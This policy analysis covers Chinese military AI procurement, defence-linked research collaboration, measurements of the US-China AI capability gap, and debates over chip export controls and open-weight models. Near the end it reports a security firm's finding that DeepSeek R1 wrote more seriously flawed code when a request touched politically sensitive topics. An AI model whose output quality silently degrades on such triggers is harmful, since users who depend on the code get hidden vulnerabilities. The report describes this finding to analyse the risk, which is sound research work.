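Nontraditional vendors aren't necessarily private or independent. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of the speech company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its new owners. Sichuan Tengden, another such vendor, received large investments from two provincial-level governments. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company that isn't state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

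McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as state-owned enterprises at 63%. They take this as a sign of real competition. But the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least two contracts and leaves out about 2,000 bidders that never won. If most of those were small companies, nontraditional vendors' real success rate would be much lower.

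### What secrecy hides, and what the policy can claim

The notices with prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. The sample leaves out classified purchases and contracts awarded by invitation. State arms groups have traditionally supplied the major weapons systems, often without competition, and the PLA publishes requests partly to find new suppliers. The public sample therefore probably makes small companies look more important to military AI than they are.

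McFaul and colleagues do not credit military-civil fusion with bringing in the new suppliers. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, when the government was opening military procurement to more companies, but China's technology sector was also growing quickly. Many of these companies might have started anyway and only later begun selling to the PLA. The data also begin in 2023, so they can't show whether nontraditional vendors won a smaller share before the reforms.

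The notices do not show a long-term trend in spending. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. CSET reports this as a 16% increase, but its counts give an increase of 20%.

### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. It focused on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, chips and satellites for later studies.

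| Purpose | Examples of requests |
|---|---|
| Command | Predicting world events from open sources; controlling more than 80 aircraft at once |
| Targeting | Recognising camouflaged people; assessing damage from drone images |
| Influencing opinion | A deepfake system with a library of material in at least ten languages |
| Sensing at sea and in space | Detecting submarines by sonar; tracking satellites' orbits |
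| Surveillance | A security system with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones |
| Communications and cyber | Interfering with satellite signals; luring intruders into decoy networks |

Probasco and colleagues chose not to count the requests in each category, because many had several purposes or gave too little detail. The requests therefore show a wide range of interests but not how much the PLA spends on each. The researchers noticed many requests for ways to find ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan. They also link the demand for decision-support software to the PLA's doubts about its own officers' judgement.

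Most budgets were small, and no request was for a major weapons system, so many of the projects were probably trials. The documents don't show whether anyone delivered a working product. Readers can't check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld its references to them as too sensitive.

### DeepSeek in military requests

The leading model companies seem to play little direct part in these contracts. McFaul and colleagues could find the headquarters of 331 suppliers, and only five are in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. But the PLA can use open-weight models without buying anything from their developers.

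In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests that name DeepSeek for translation, drone control and propaganda. One military unit wanted a cyber-training system that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

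A request that names DeepSeek is good evidence that the military is interested in the model, but not that the company helped. The chip order was also tiny compared with the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they acknowledge they can't judge how widely the PLA uses it. They argue that limiting Chinese companies' access to American chips would also slow military AI. That makes sense for future models, but the PLA can keep using the weights it already has.

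### Technology shared with the police

Some military requests overlap with police work. One was for visitor-registration terminals that could exchange data with the police ministry's private mobile network. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and a similar request combined such systems with translation loudspeakers and drones that broadcast announcements. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sometimes supplies technology to local police, so the systems may have been for police rather than soldiers.

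Several suppliers work for both the military and the police. iFlytek helped develop a system for recognising voices in large volumes of recordings and took part in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. CETC built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system that the authorities used in the mass detentions in Xinjiang. The study of facial-recognition contracts by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggests that police work can also help a company's civilian business.

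### Defence universities and laboratories

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are public universities with close ties to the PLA and the arms industry. They include Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and all seven report to MIIT, the industry ministry. Together they won 114 of the contracts in CSET's sample. Harbin Engineering University, another of the seven, won a contract for software to reorganise the missions of underwater drone swarms.

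Civilian universities win contracts too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates false targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, rates it "low risk". Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and did not list eight.

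American concern about joint research has concentrated on a smaller group of laboratories, those officially designated for defence research. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) found 1,793 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that American researchers had written with 45 of these laboratories. The study comes from the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter safeguards.

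The papers cover all the sciences, and only a small share concern AI. Four laboratories account for 37% of the papers. Three specialise in metals and welding, which have uses in aerospace and hypersonic weapons, and the fourth belongs to an institute that models nuclear weapons.

A powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University has the most papers, 285. Stoff and colleagues admit that no current authoritative source explicitly calls it a defence laboratory, so they infer its status from its military research. That inference may be right, but it affects a quarter of the 313 papers that acknowledged American federal funding.

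The study's best-known figure, $943.5 million, is the total value of the American grants credited in the papers, not money that went to Chinese laboratories. If a $10 million grant produced 50 papers and one had a co-author from a defence laboratory, the full $10 million would count. The figure also leaves out grants whose value the researchers couldn't find, so it is a poor measure of how much American money supported the joint work.

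### Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai institute

In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks published a report on Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded SAIRI in 2018, and it is a different organisation from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, around 3,000 of them with foreign co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025).

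The Human Rights Foundation, the campaign group that paid for the study, gives more detail in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). SAIRI's director is a senior CETC scientist, and the institute works with the police ministry. Zhejiang Lab works with six PLA institutes and was a formal partner in a project at Britain's University of Bath on recognising people by their walk, a technique that Chinese police use when cameras can't see faces.

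The Bath project is stronger evidence of a risk than a co-authored paper alone, because the partnership was formal and the technology has an obvious police use. Some of the other examples are much weaker. The Human Rights Foundation warns that AlphaTracker, another joint project, could continuously monitor individuals in crowds, while NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour. Software for tracking mice might help someone track people, but so might much ordinary computer-vision research.

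### How each report defines a tie

The size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as a tie. Before the 2026 study, Stoff had counted about 27,000 American papers written with any Chinese institution that was part of the military or supported defence research, 15 times the number written with designated defence laboratories over a similar period. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, an American congressional report on Pentagon-funded research, also uses a broad definition. It includes universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, and the agency has a role at 58 or more civilian universities.

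| Source | Who wrote or paid for it | What counts as a tie |
|---|---|---|
| McFaul and colleagues | CSET, a university research centre | A public AI contract, usually from the PLA |
| Stoff and colleagues | A research-security non-profit | A joint paper with a designated defence laboratory and no more than 15 authors |
| Strategy Risks | A consultancy, paid by the Human Rights Foundation | A joint paper with either of two laboratories linked to the police or military |
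| House Select Committee on the CCP | American politicians | Joint work with a wide range of defence-linked institutions |

A contract is the most direct of these ties because the supplier agreed to do something for the military. A joint paper shows only that people worked together, and their project may have ended years before publication.

### Should researchers keep working together?

Stoff and colleagues argue that working with a defence laboratory is dangerous even when the subject is civilian, because the laboratory's job includes finding military uses for its research. Anyone can read the published paper, but a partner also learns which methods failed, how to run the equipment and what the other team plans to try next. Stoff and colleagues want Congress to deny federal science funding to researchers and institutions that work with certain Chinese organisations. The number of joint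 papers had fallen only modestly by 2024, despite years of official warnings.

Cutting ties would also harm Western science considerably. MERICS found that European and Chinese researchers co-authored nearly 37,000 AI-related papers from 2017 to 2022. In 2021, 21% of British AI research had a Chinese co-author. Some of those projects would have gone ahead without Chinese partners, so the figure overstates the likely loss, but replacing so many collaborators would take years. McFaul and colleagues warn that a blanket American ban could isolate American scientists, especially if allies didn't join it.

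After a congressional report in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua.

Judging researchers by their university is unfair to most of them, since a particular Tsinghua chemist may have no part in the university's seven military contracts. But checking each laboratory is hard, partly because only two of the 45 defence laboratories use "defence" in any of their English names. A foreign scientist who doesn't read Chinese could easily miss a laboratory's connection to defence, so a rule covering whole universities is tempting.

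A rule based on the laboratory and the project would be fairer and would probably prevent most of the harm. There is a strong case for refusing to work with an institute that models nuclear weapons, whatever the subject of the paper. The case for refusing to work with a civilian department on an open AI project is much weaker, because the PLA could read the results and download the code even if no foreigner had taken part.

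## How far China is from the United States and other AI powers

In 2026, informed people disagreed about how far the best Chinese AI models were behind the best American ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated two to three months. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng estimated six to 18 months. Measurements of the capability gap, the difference between the best Chinese and best American models in test scores or in months, vary almost as much. The testers used different tests on different dates, and some compared open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones.

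### The main measurements

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, tracks the percentage difference between the scores of US and Chinese AI models. Citing the LiveBench ranking of language models, it put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that the gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. The newspaper doesn't name the test, but it also gives 9% for May, so the figures probably belong to one series.

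Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared open-weight models with closed ones. It used data from METR, an American organisation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. It found that the open models were about 4.4 months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

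Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open and closed models on the same scale for the first months of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

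| Source | Period | Gap | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Chinese and American |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Chinese and American |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% | Chinese and American |
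| Mozilla | Up to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months | Open-weight and closed |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | About 3% | Chinese and American |

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models roughly compares China with the United States. This comparison could miss a stronger closed Chinese model, but in Epoch's spring data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

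A figure of nine months also circulated in late November. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models "may" fall behind by "up to" that much, which is a warning about a possible future gap rather than a measurement.

### Why some tests show a small gap

A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. CAISI's results include some saturated tests and some that still separate the models:

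| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 100% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 74% | 81% | 73% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private) | 44% | 78% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 71% | 32% |

On GPQA Diamond, only six percentage points separate V4 from GPT-5.5, but V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong. CAISI's method takes this into account. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and fits them to the results with this formula:

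chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4's odds of success, so on a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Public questions cause a different problem, because they can leak into training data and developers can practise on them. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. PortBench may simply be harder, which would widen the gap for a weaker model from any country. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4 on both tests, so the wider gap on PortBench does not establish that DeepSeek trained for the public test.

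Developers also choose which results to publish. V4 matched American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own tests, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Moonshot published results from 35 tests with Kimi K3, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 scored slightly lower than Sol on an independent index.

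CAISI has its own interest in the results. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in response to an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In its favour, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, but outsiders can't rerun PortBench.

Stanford's 2.7% is probably the least informative of these figures. Earlier editions of the AI Index took this comparison from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 edition did the same, the figure is a percentage of a rating whose zero point is arbitrary. With ratings of about 1,500, a 2.7% difference would mean that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That would be good evidence that ordinary users barely notice the gap, but little evidence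 of how the models compare on a programming task that takes a week.

### Did the gap widen in the autumn?

On 8 December, 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with four points in January. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, changed the index several times in between. Its version history and announcements show how much of the increase came from the tests:

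| Date in 2026 | Version | Gap in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 4 | New tests and a new scale |
| July | 4.1 | 3 | More agent tasks; Kimi K3 released |
| October, before the change | 4.3 | 3 | Harder tests; new models on both sides |
| 27 October | 5.0 | 12 | New tests, with little change in the models |
| 8 December | 5.0.1 | 18 | New models; one test regraded |

About nine points therefore came from the switch to version 5 and about six from later releases. On 23 October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, but four days later, on the new version, K3.1 Pro was seventh at best. The January figure isn't comparable either, because VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 had cut the top scores from 73 to about 50.

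Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of Version 5 on tests with private questions or answers, up from 45%. Four long agent tests, in which a model carries out a project instead of answering a question, make up 55% of the total. Chinese models did badly on some of these. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the scientific projects and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash completed 13%, according to 虎嗅.

Agent tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but it helps explain why the gap between two models can be 3% on one test and much larger on another.

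The new index could also be unfair to Chinese models. It tests them in English, and Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese. Claude, GPT and Gemini models score part of the office-work test, which counts for 15%, and they may give higher scores to answers written in a style like their own. But a program marks the scientific projects, where the Chinese models were furthest behind, so biased scoring can't explain most of the gap.

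The gap has widened by six points since October because American companies made real progress, raising their top score from 58 to 65. The best Chinese score rose only from 46 to 47, and even that may not reflect progress. K3.1 Pro gained the point without a new release, probably because Artificial Analysis regraded a physics test in November. MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December, also scored 47, as IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported.

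M4 was still a big improvement on MiniMax's previous model, M3, which scored 19. M4 completed 43% of the scientific projects, while M3 completed less than 1%. Other Chinese developers are catching up with Moonshot faster than with American developers.

A shortage of chips is the most likely reason Chinese models lag in agent work. Training an agent takes a great deal of compute because it must attempt long tasks repeatedly. According to an estimate cited by 虎嗅, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute but only five times that of ByteDance's research team. MiniMax subtitled its announcement of M4 "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". American defences against distillation may also have contributed to the lag, since the disputed requests focused on coding and agent work.

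But six weeks is a short time, and it included a burst of American releases. MiniMax is already developing M4.1, which it expects to narrow the gap with Claude Opus 5.5, but not necessarily to beat it.

### Converting points into months

A gap in points becomes a lag in months if the best models improve at a steady rate:

lag in months = score gap ÷ the frontier's yearly gain × 12

Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-point gap equals six months. If the frontier sped up to 20 points a year, the same gap would equal about four months.

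Another method is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the data Epoch AI published in May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind.

| Method | Comparison | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, on 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 5.3 months |
| Formula, on 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 6.6 months |
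| Matching dates | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 5.0 months |

The formula's answer rose by more than a month in three days because OpenAI released a new model. Matching dates avoids that problem but is still imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above earlier models, so a Chinese model with a score of 153 would have got the same date as K2.6. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, although errors that affect every model in the same direction would partly cancel out.

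A lag of five to eight months fits the evidence from the spring better than the four-month average from Edwards and Emberson, and it agrees with CAISI's result. Edwards and Emberson also give an average gap of eight points, which the formula converts to almost seven months. They compare this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.5, released in January, scored below GPT-5, which was then almost six months old.

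The formula can't convert December's 18-point gap into months, because its rate of 14 points a year applies to Epoch's index, which uses a different scale. The dates do give a minimum lag. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September according to *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026), scored 57 on version 5. M4 scored 47 exactly three months later, so it was at least three months behind. The lag is longer if an older American model would also have scored 47.

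All these methods compare released models, but companies may hold back a finished model for months. Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. If an American company waits four months to release a model and a Chinese company waits one, a six-month gap between their releases means a nine-month gap between their laboratories. Chinese companies that publish weights to attract users have a reason to release quickly, so public comparisons probably make the laboratories look closer than they are.

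### What a task costs

Chinese developers long had a clear advantage in price. Mozilla found that in early September the best open model scored three points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests.

Prices per token can mislead, because some models write far more tokens than others to do the same work. M4 charges $3.10 per million output tokens, less than a third of the median for comparable models. But it wrote 143 million tokens to complete the index, twice the median, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. The price of a finished task is therefore a better guide:

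| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | United States | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | United States | 51 | $0.96 |
| MiniMax-M4 | China | 47 | $1.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 | $3.68 |
| GLM-5.4 | China | 42 | $5.08 |

By December, two American models were both better and cheaper than the best Chinese ones. The change had started by July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two new American models cost less than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at the same score. Only a week earlier, GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at that level. Chinese laboratories had cut costs with more efficient designs, but they published those designs, and American companies could combine similar ideas with better chips. These prices are for using the developer's service, so buyers who run open weights on their own computers may still pay less.

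### Investment, robots and adoption

The United States' lead is largest in private investment. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States. BMI's ratio of 23 to one between American and Chinese investment would put China's total at about $12 billion. DeepSeek's second funding round alone raised more than that in 2026, so the ratio has probably fallen. American limits on investment in China and the state's dominance of Chinese private equity help explain the gap.

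China leads in factory robots, according to the same index. Its huge manufacturing sector buys them, suppliers of motors and sensors are close to the factories, and officials reward automation. But most industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need little AI. Robots that have to cope with unfamiliar surroundings are still unreliable everywhere, and the index reports a success rate of only 12% on real-world tasks. China's lead therefore gives it customers and engineering experience for the next generation of robots, but doesn't prove that its robots are more intelligent.

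The official percentages don't establish that China leads in AI adoption, because the two countries survey different kinds of companies. The Chinese industry ministry's figure of just over 30% excludes the smallest manufacturers, while official American surveys cover businesses of all sizes in most industries, including many with only a handful of employees. The American percentage could therefore be lower because the companies surveyed are smaller. A fair comparison would require asking similar companies in both countries the same question.

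China has a stronger official push for AI adoption through AI Plus, which can spread a tool quickly through large organisations, but adoption targets do little to help a small factory with poor data.

### Use outside China

Chinese models are used more abroad than their test scores suggest. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, more than any other model, according to China Daily. GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion, Tencent's Hy4 Preview came fourth, and Xiaomi had two models in the top ten.

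Cheap models tend to do well in a ranking by tokens because developers use them for bulk work such as sorting documents. A bank might send a thousand times as much text to V4.1-Flash as to Claude and still pay more for Claude. The ranking doesn't measure the Chinese companies' revenue.

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is a clearer case of a foreign organisation building on a Chinese model. On 3 September it released an Arabic model that it had made by further training MiniMax M3. 范 calls HUMAIN's model the world's first large language model for Arabic, although Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, came out in 2023. M3 later scored only 19 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. HUMAIN evidently cared more about having weights it could adapt and run itself than about getting the highest score, and the leading American companies don't release the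 weights of their best models.

### Europe, the rest of Asia and the Gulf

China is a clear second in frontier models. In July, four American and two Chinese developers had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index. On 8 December, American models held the top ten places, and Chinese models held the 12th, 13th, 15th, 16th and 17th. The number of places depends partly on how many versions each company releases, but no third country comes close to China on either measure.

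**European Union.** France's Mistral is the best-known European developer of language models. In Epoch AI's data, its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1, released almost four months earlier. This is only one result, and Mistral has since released newer models. The EU matters more in chipmaking because of ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines.

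**United Kingdom.** Britain's position depends on how one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Epoch's older data list its models under both countries, while the May 2026 data list them under the United States alone. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the older data, so Britain shares credit for the world's leading model there only if DeepMind's models count as partly British. Britain has the researchers, but Google controls the company and its computers.

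**South Korea and Japan.** South Korean companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers badly need. Japan supplies silicon wafers, chemicals and machines to chip factories. Neither country had a developer among the six above 50 points, but both can affect how many AI chips China makes.

India has a very large number of software engineers and potential users. Like Japan and South Korea, it had no developer in that group of six. Indian companies can build products on Chinese or American models without training their own, which costs less but leaves them dependent on foreign developers for new versions.

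Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and cheap energy for data centres. They need American permission to buy the best Nvidia chips, but HUMAIN's Arabic model shows that they will also use Chinese weights. They are therefore important customers for both the United States and China, and either country could lose them by making its technology harder to get.

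## What the pattern implies for strategic competition

Officials and analysts recommend opposite policies based on the same facts about Chinese AI. For example, some conclude from China's chip shortage that Washington should tighten its export controls, while others conclude that the controls are helping Huawei.

### Spreading AI or leading at the frontier

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that new technologies change the balance of power mainly by spreading across industries. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. These technologies raise productivity slowly because companies first have to reorganise their work and find enough trained engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United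 States became the leading industrial power. Ding argues that it did so by using machine tools in more industries and training more mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan dominated memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it in the most factories, hospitals and offices will gain more than the country with the best model. China's leaders take a similar view, and AI Plus is largely a programme for spreading AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping compared AI to a "lead goose", which China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026) explains as its ability to pull other sectors forward. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in the Party journal 红旗文稿 (Red Flag Manuscript), argues that the contest is moving from the size of models to their practical use. Yang considers practical use China's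 strength because the country's millions of manufacturers can supply developers with real problems.

But Ding's theory doesn't predict that China will win. In a 2023 article, Ding found China much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Some American commentators assume the reverse. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, for example, warns that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones, though official statistics aren't yet enough to show whether this is true.

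People who put the frontier first reply that AI, unlike the electric motor and Ding's other examples, could help design its successors. If models do more of that research, a small lead might grow. Some Chinese developers take this possibility seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

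This reply has to assume that the follower gets a smaller speed-up than the leader, or that the leader uses its head start to hold the follower back. Otherwise the lag in months does not grow. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year and a Chinese laboratory is six months, or seven points, behind. The American leader then builds a model that doubles its speed of research, and six months later the Chinese laboratory builds an equally good model and doubles its own speed. The Chinese laboratory is then 14 points behind, but at the new speed that is still a six-month lag.

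The value of a lead also depends on how quickly it can be used. Economic growth from AI depends on adoption by thousands of companies, which takes years, but a small team could use a new model to attack another country's computers within days. A six-month lead may therefore matter a great deal to security services while adding very little to national income.

### Should Washington tighten chip controls?

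Chinese laboratories would probably get a smaller speed-up from self-improving AI because they have fewer chips. Supporters of tighter controls want to preserve that disadvantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

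The "China syndrome" article asks the Senate to pass the bill on rented computing power, which the House approved 369 to 22. It also calls for cloud providers to check who their customers are and for the Commerce Department to report every licence to Congress. Its main evidence that licensing is too lax is a New York Times report that officials had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company with an empty registered office. It also cites a report that China's Ministry of State Security has made getting round the controls a national priority.

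Critics answer that the controls guarantee customers for Huawei. Yang similarly argues, from the Chinese side, that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and that the blockade could free China from the Western habit of just adding more computing power and electricity. But Yang also admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, that its own software is incomplete and that foreign companies dominate the main deep-learning frameworks. These admissions are better evidence than Yang's optimism, because writers in a Party journal have little reason to invent such weaknesses.

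Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips, and that China was probably "many years behind". If Beijing is already steering buyers away from legal American chips, relaxing the export controls would not win the market back for Nvidia. Chinese laboratories still rent and smuggle better chips, so the small number of H200 orders doesn't mean that they have enough.

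Chips remain the main limit on AI in China, where power is plentiful. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay published by the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club in Beijing, writes that the industry now sees electricity as a tighter constraint than chips. That claim fits Britain, where, as Zhou notes, OpenAI decided in April 2026 to pause a computing project over power prices and slow grid connections.

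Whether tighter controls are worthwhile depends partly on the argument about diffusion. They hold China back most over the next few years, but they may also encourage a strong Chinese chip industry, which would matter for decades. That trade-off is much easier to justify for someone who expects AI to speed up its own development soon than for someone who expects it to spread slowly through the economy. Limits on memory and chipmaking machines are easier to defend than limits on finished chips, because they don't add to Huawei's sales.

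### Open-weight models as influence

Zhou describes low prices and open weights as a Chinese approach that challenges the profits of closed American models. Zhou adds that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 cost much less to use than comparable American models, sometimes less than a tenth as much. The expected result is influence among countries and companies that can't afford American models or don't trust their suppliers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) likewise describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

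Price has become a weaker argument for using Chinese models. Zhou compares prices per token, but by December some American models completed a task for less than the best Chinese ones. Trust is a better argument. According to Zhou, Europe is using Chinese open models, among others, to depend less on American suppliers. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists three open questions for Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more countries to use American AI. Tighter control of access could strengthen Europe's motive, because a government that fears losing access to an American service has a reason to keep a Chinese model on its own computers.

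Running a Chinese model locally keeps a customer's data off Chinese servers, but it doesn't make the model safe. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when a request mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. A bank that tested R1 only on ordinary requests would have missed this. CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

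Users can also remove some of the censorship. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions the model had avoided, and published the result. A small country's education ministry may not have the engineers to do the same, or may not notice what the model leaves out.

Dependence is a weaker objection. China couldn't switch off a foreign hospital's downloaded copy of Qwen, so the weights give Beijing little power over the hospital. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN built its Arabic model on MiniMax M3 and could build the next one on a different model. Lasting influence would have to come from things customers keep needing, such as new versions, cloud services or Chinese chips.

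Chinese developers have clearly gained users and a good reputation abroad through open models. There is much less evidence that these models have won political support for China. American companies can compete for the same users, and Zhou notes that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight version of its strongest model, in August 2026.

### Does closer control strengthen China?

Beijing's exit and investment rules treat researchers, companies and unpublished methods as national assets that could leave. Yang argues more broadly for a strong state. The "new-type whole-nation system" can concentrate resources, prevent duplicated work and support basic research that takes many years and may fail. Private investors often avoid such research, so state support is an advantage in some fields.

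China's best-known models, however, came mostly from private companies making their own technical choices. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translated discussion between leading Chinese AI figures, one speaker says China has many very strong people who will improve anything once somebody has proved it possible, but may still lack people who will start something new or make a very risky bet. Yang, who argues for state leadership, describes the same weakness as a habit of "following" innovation.

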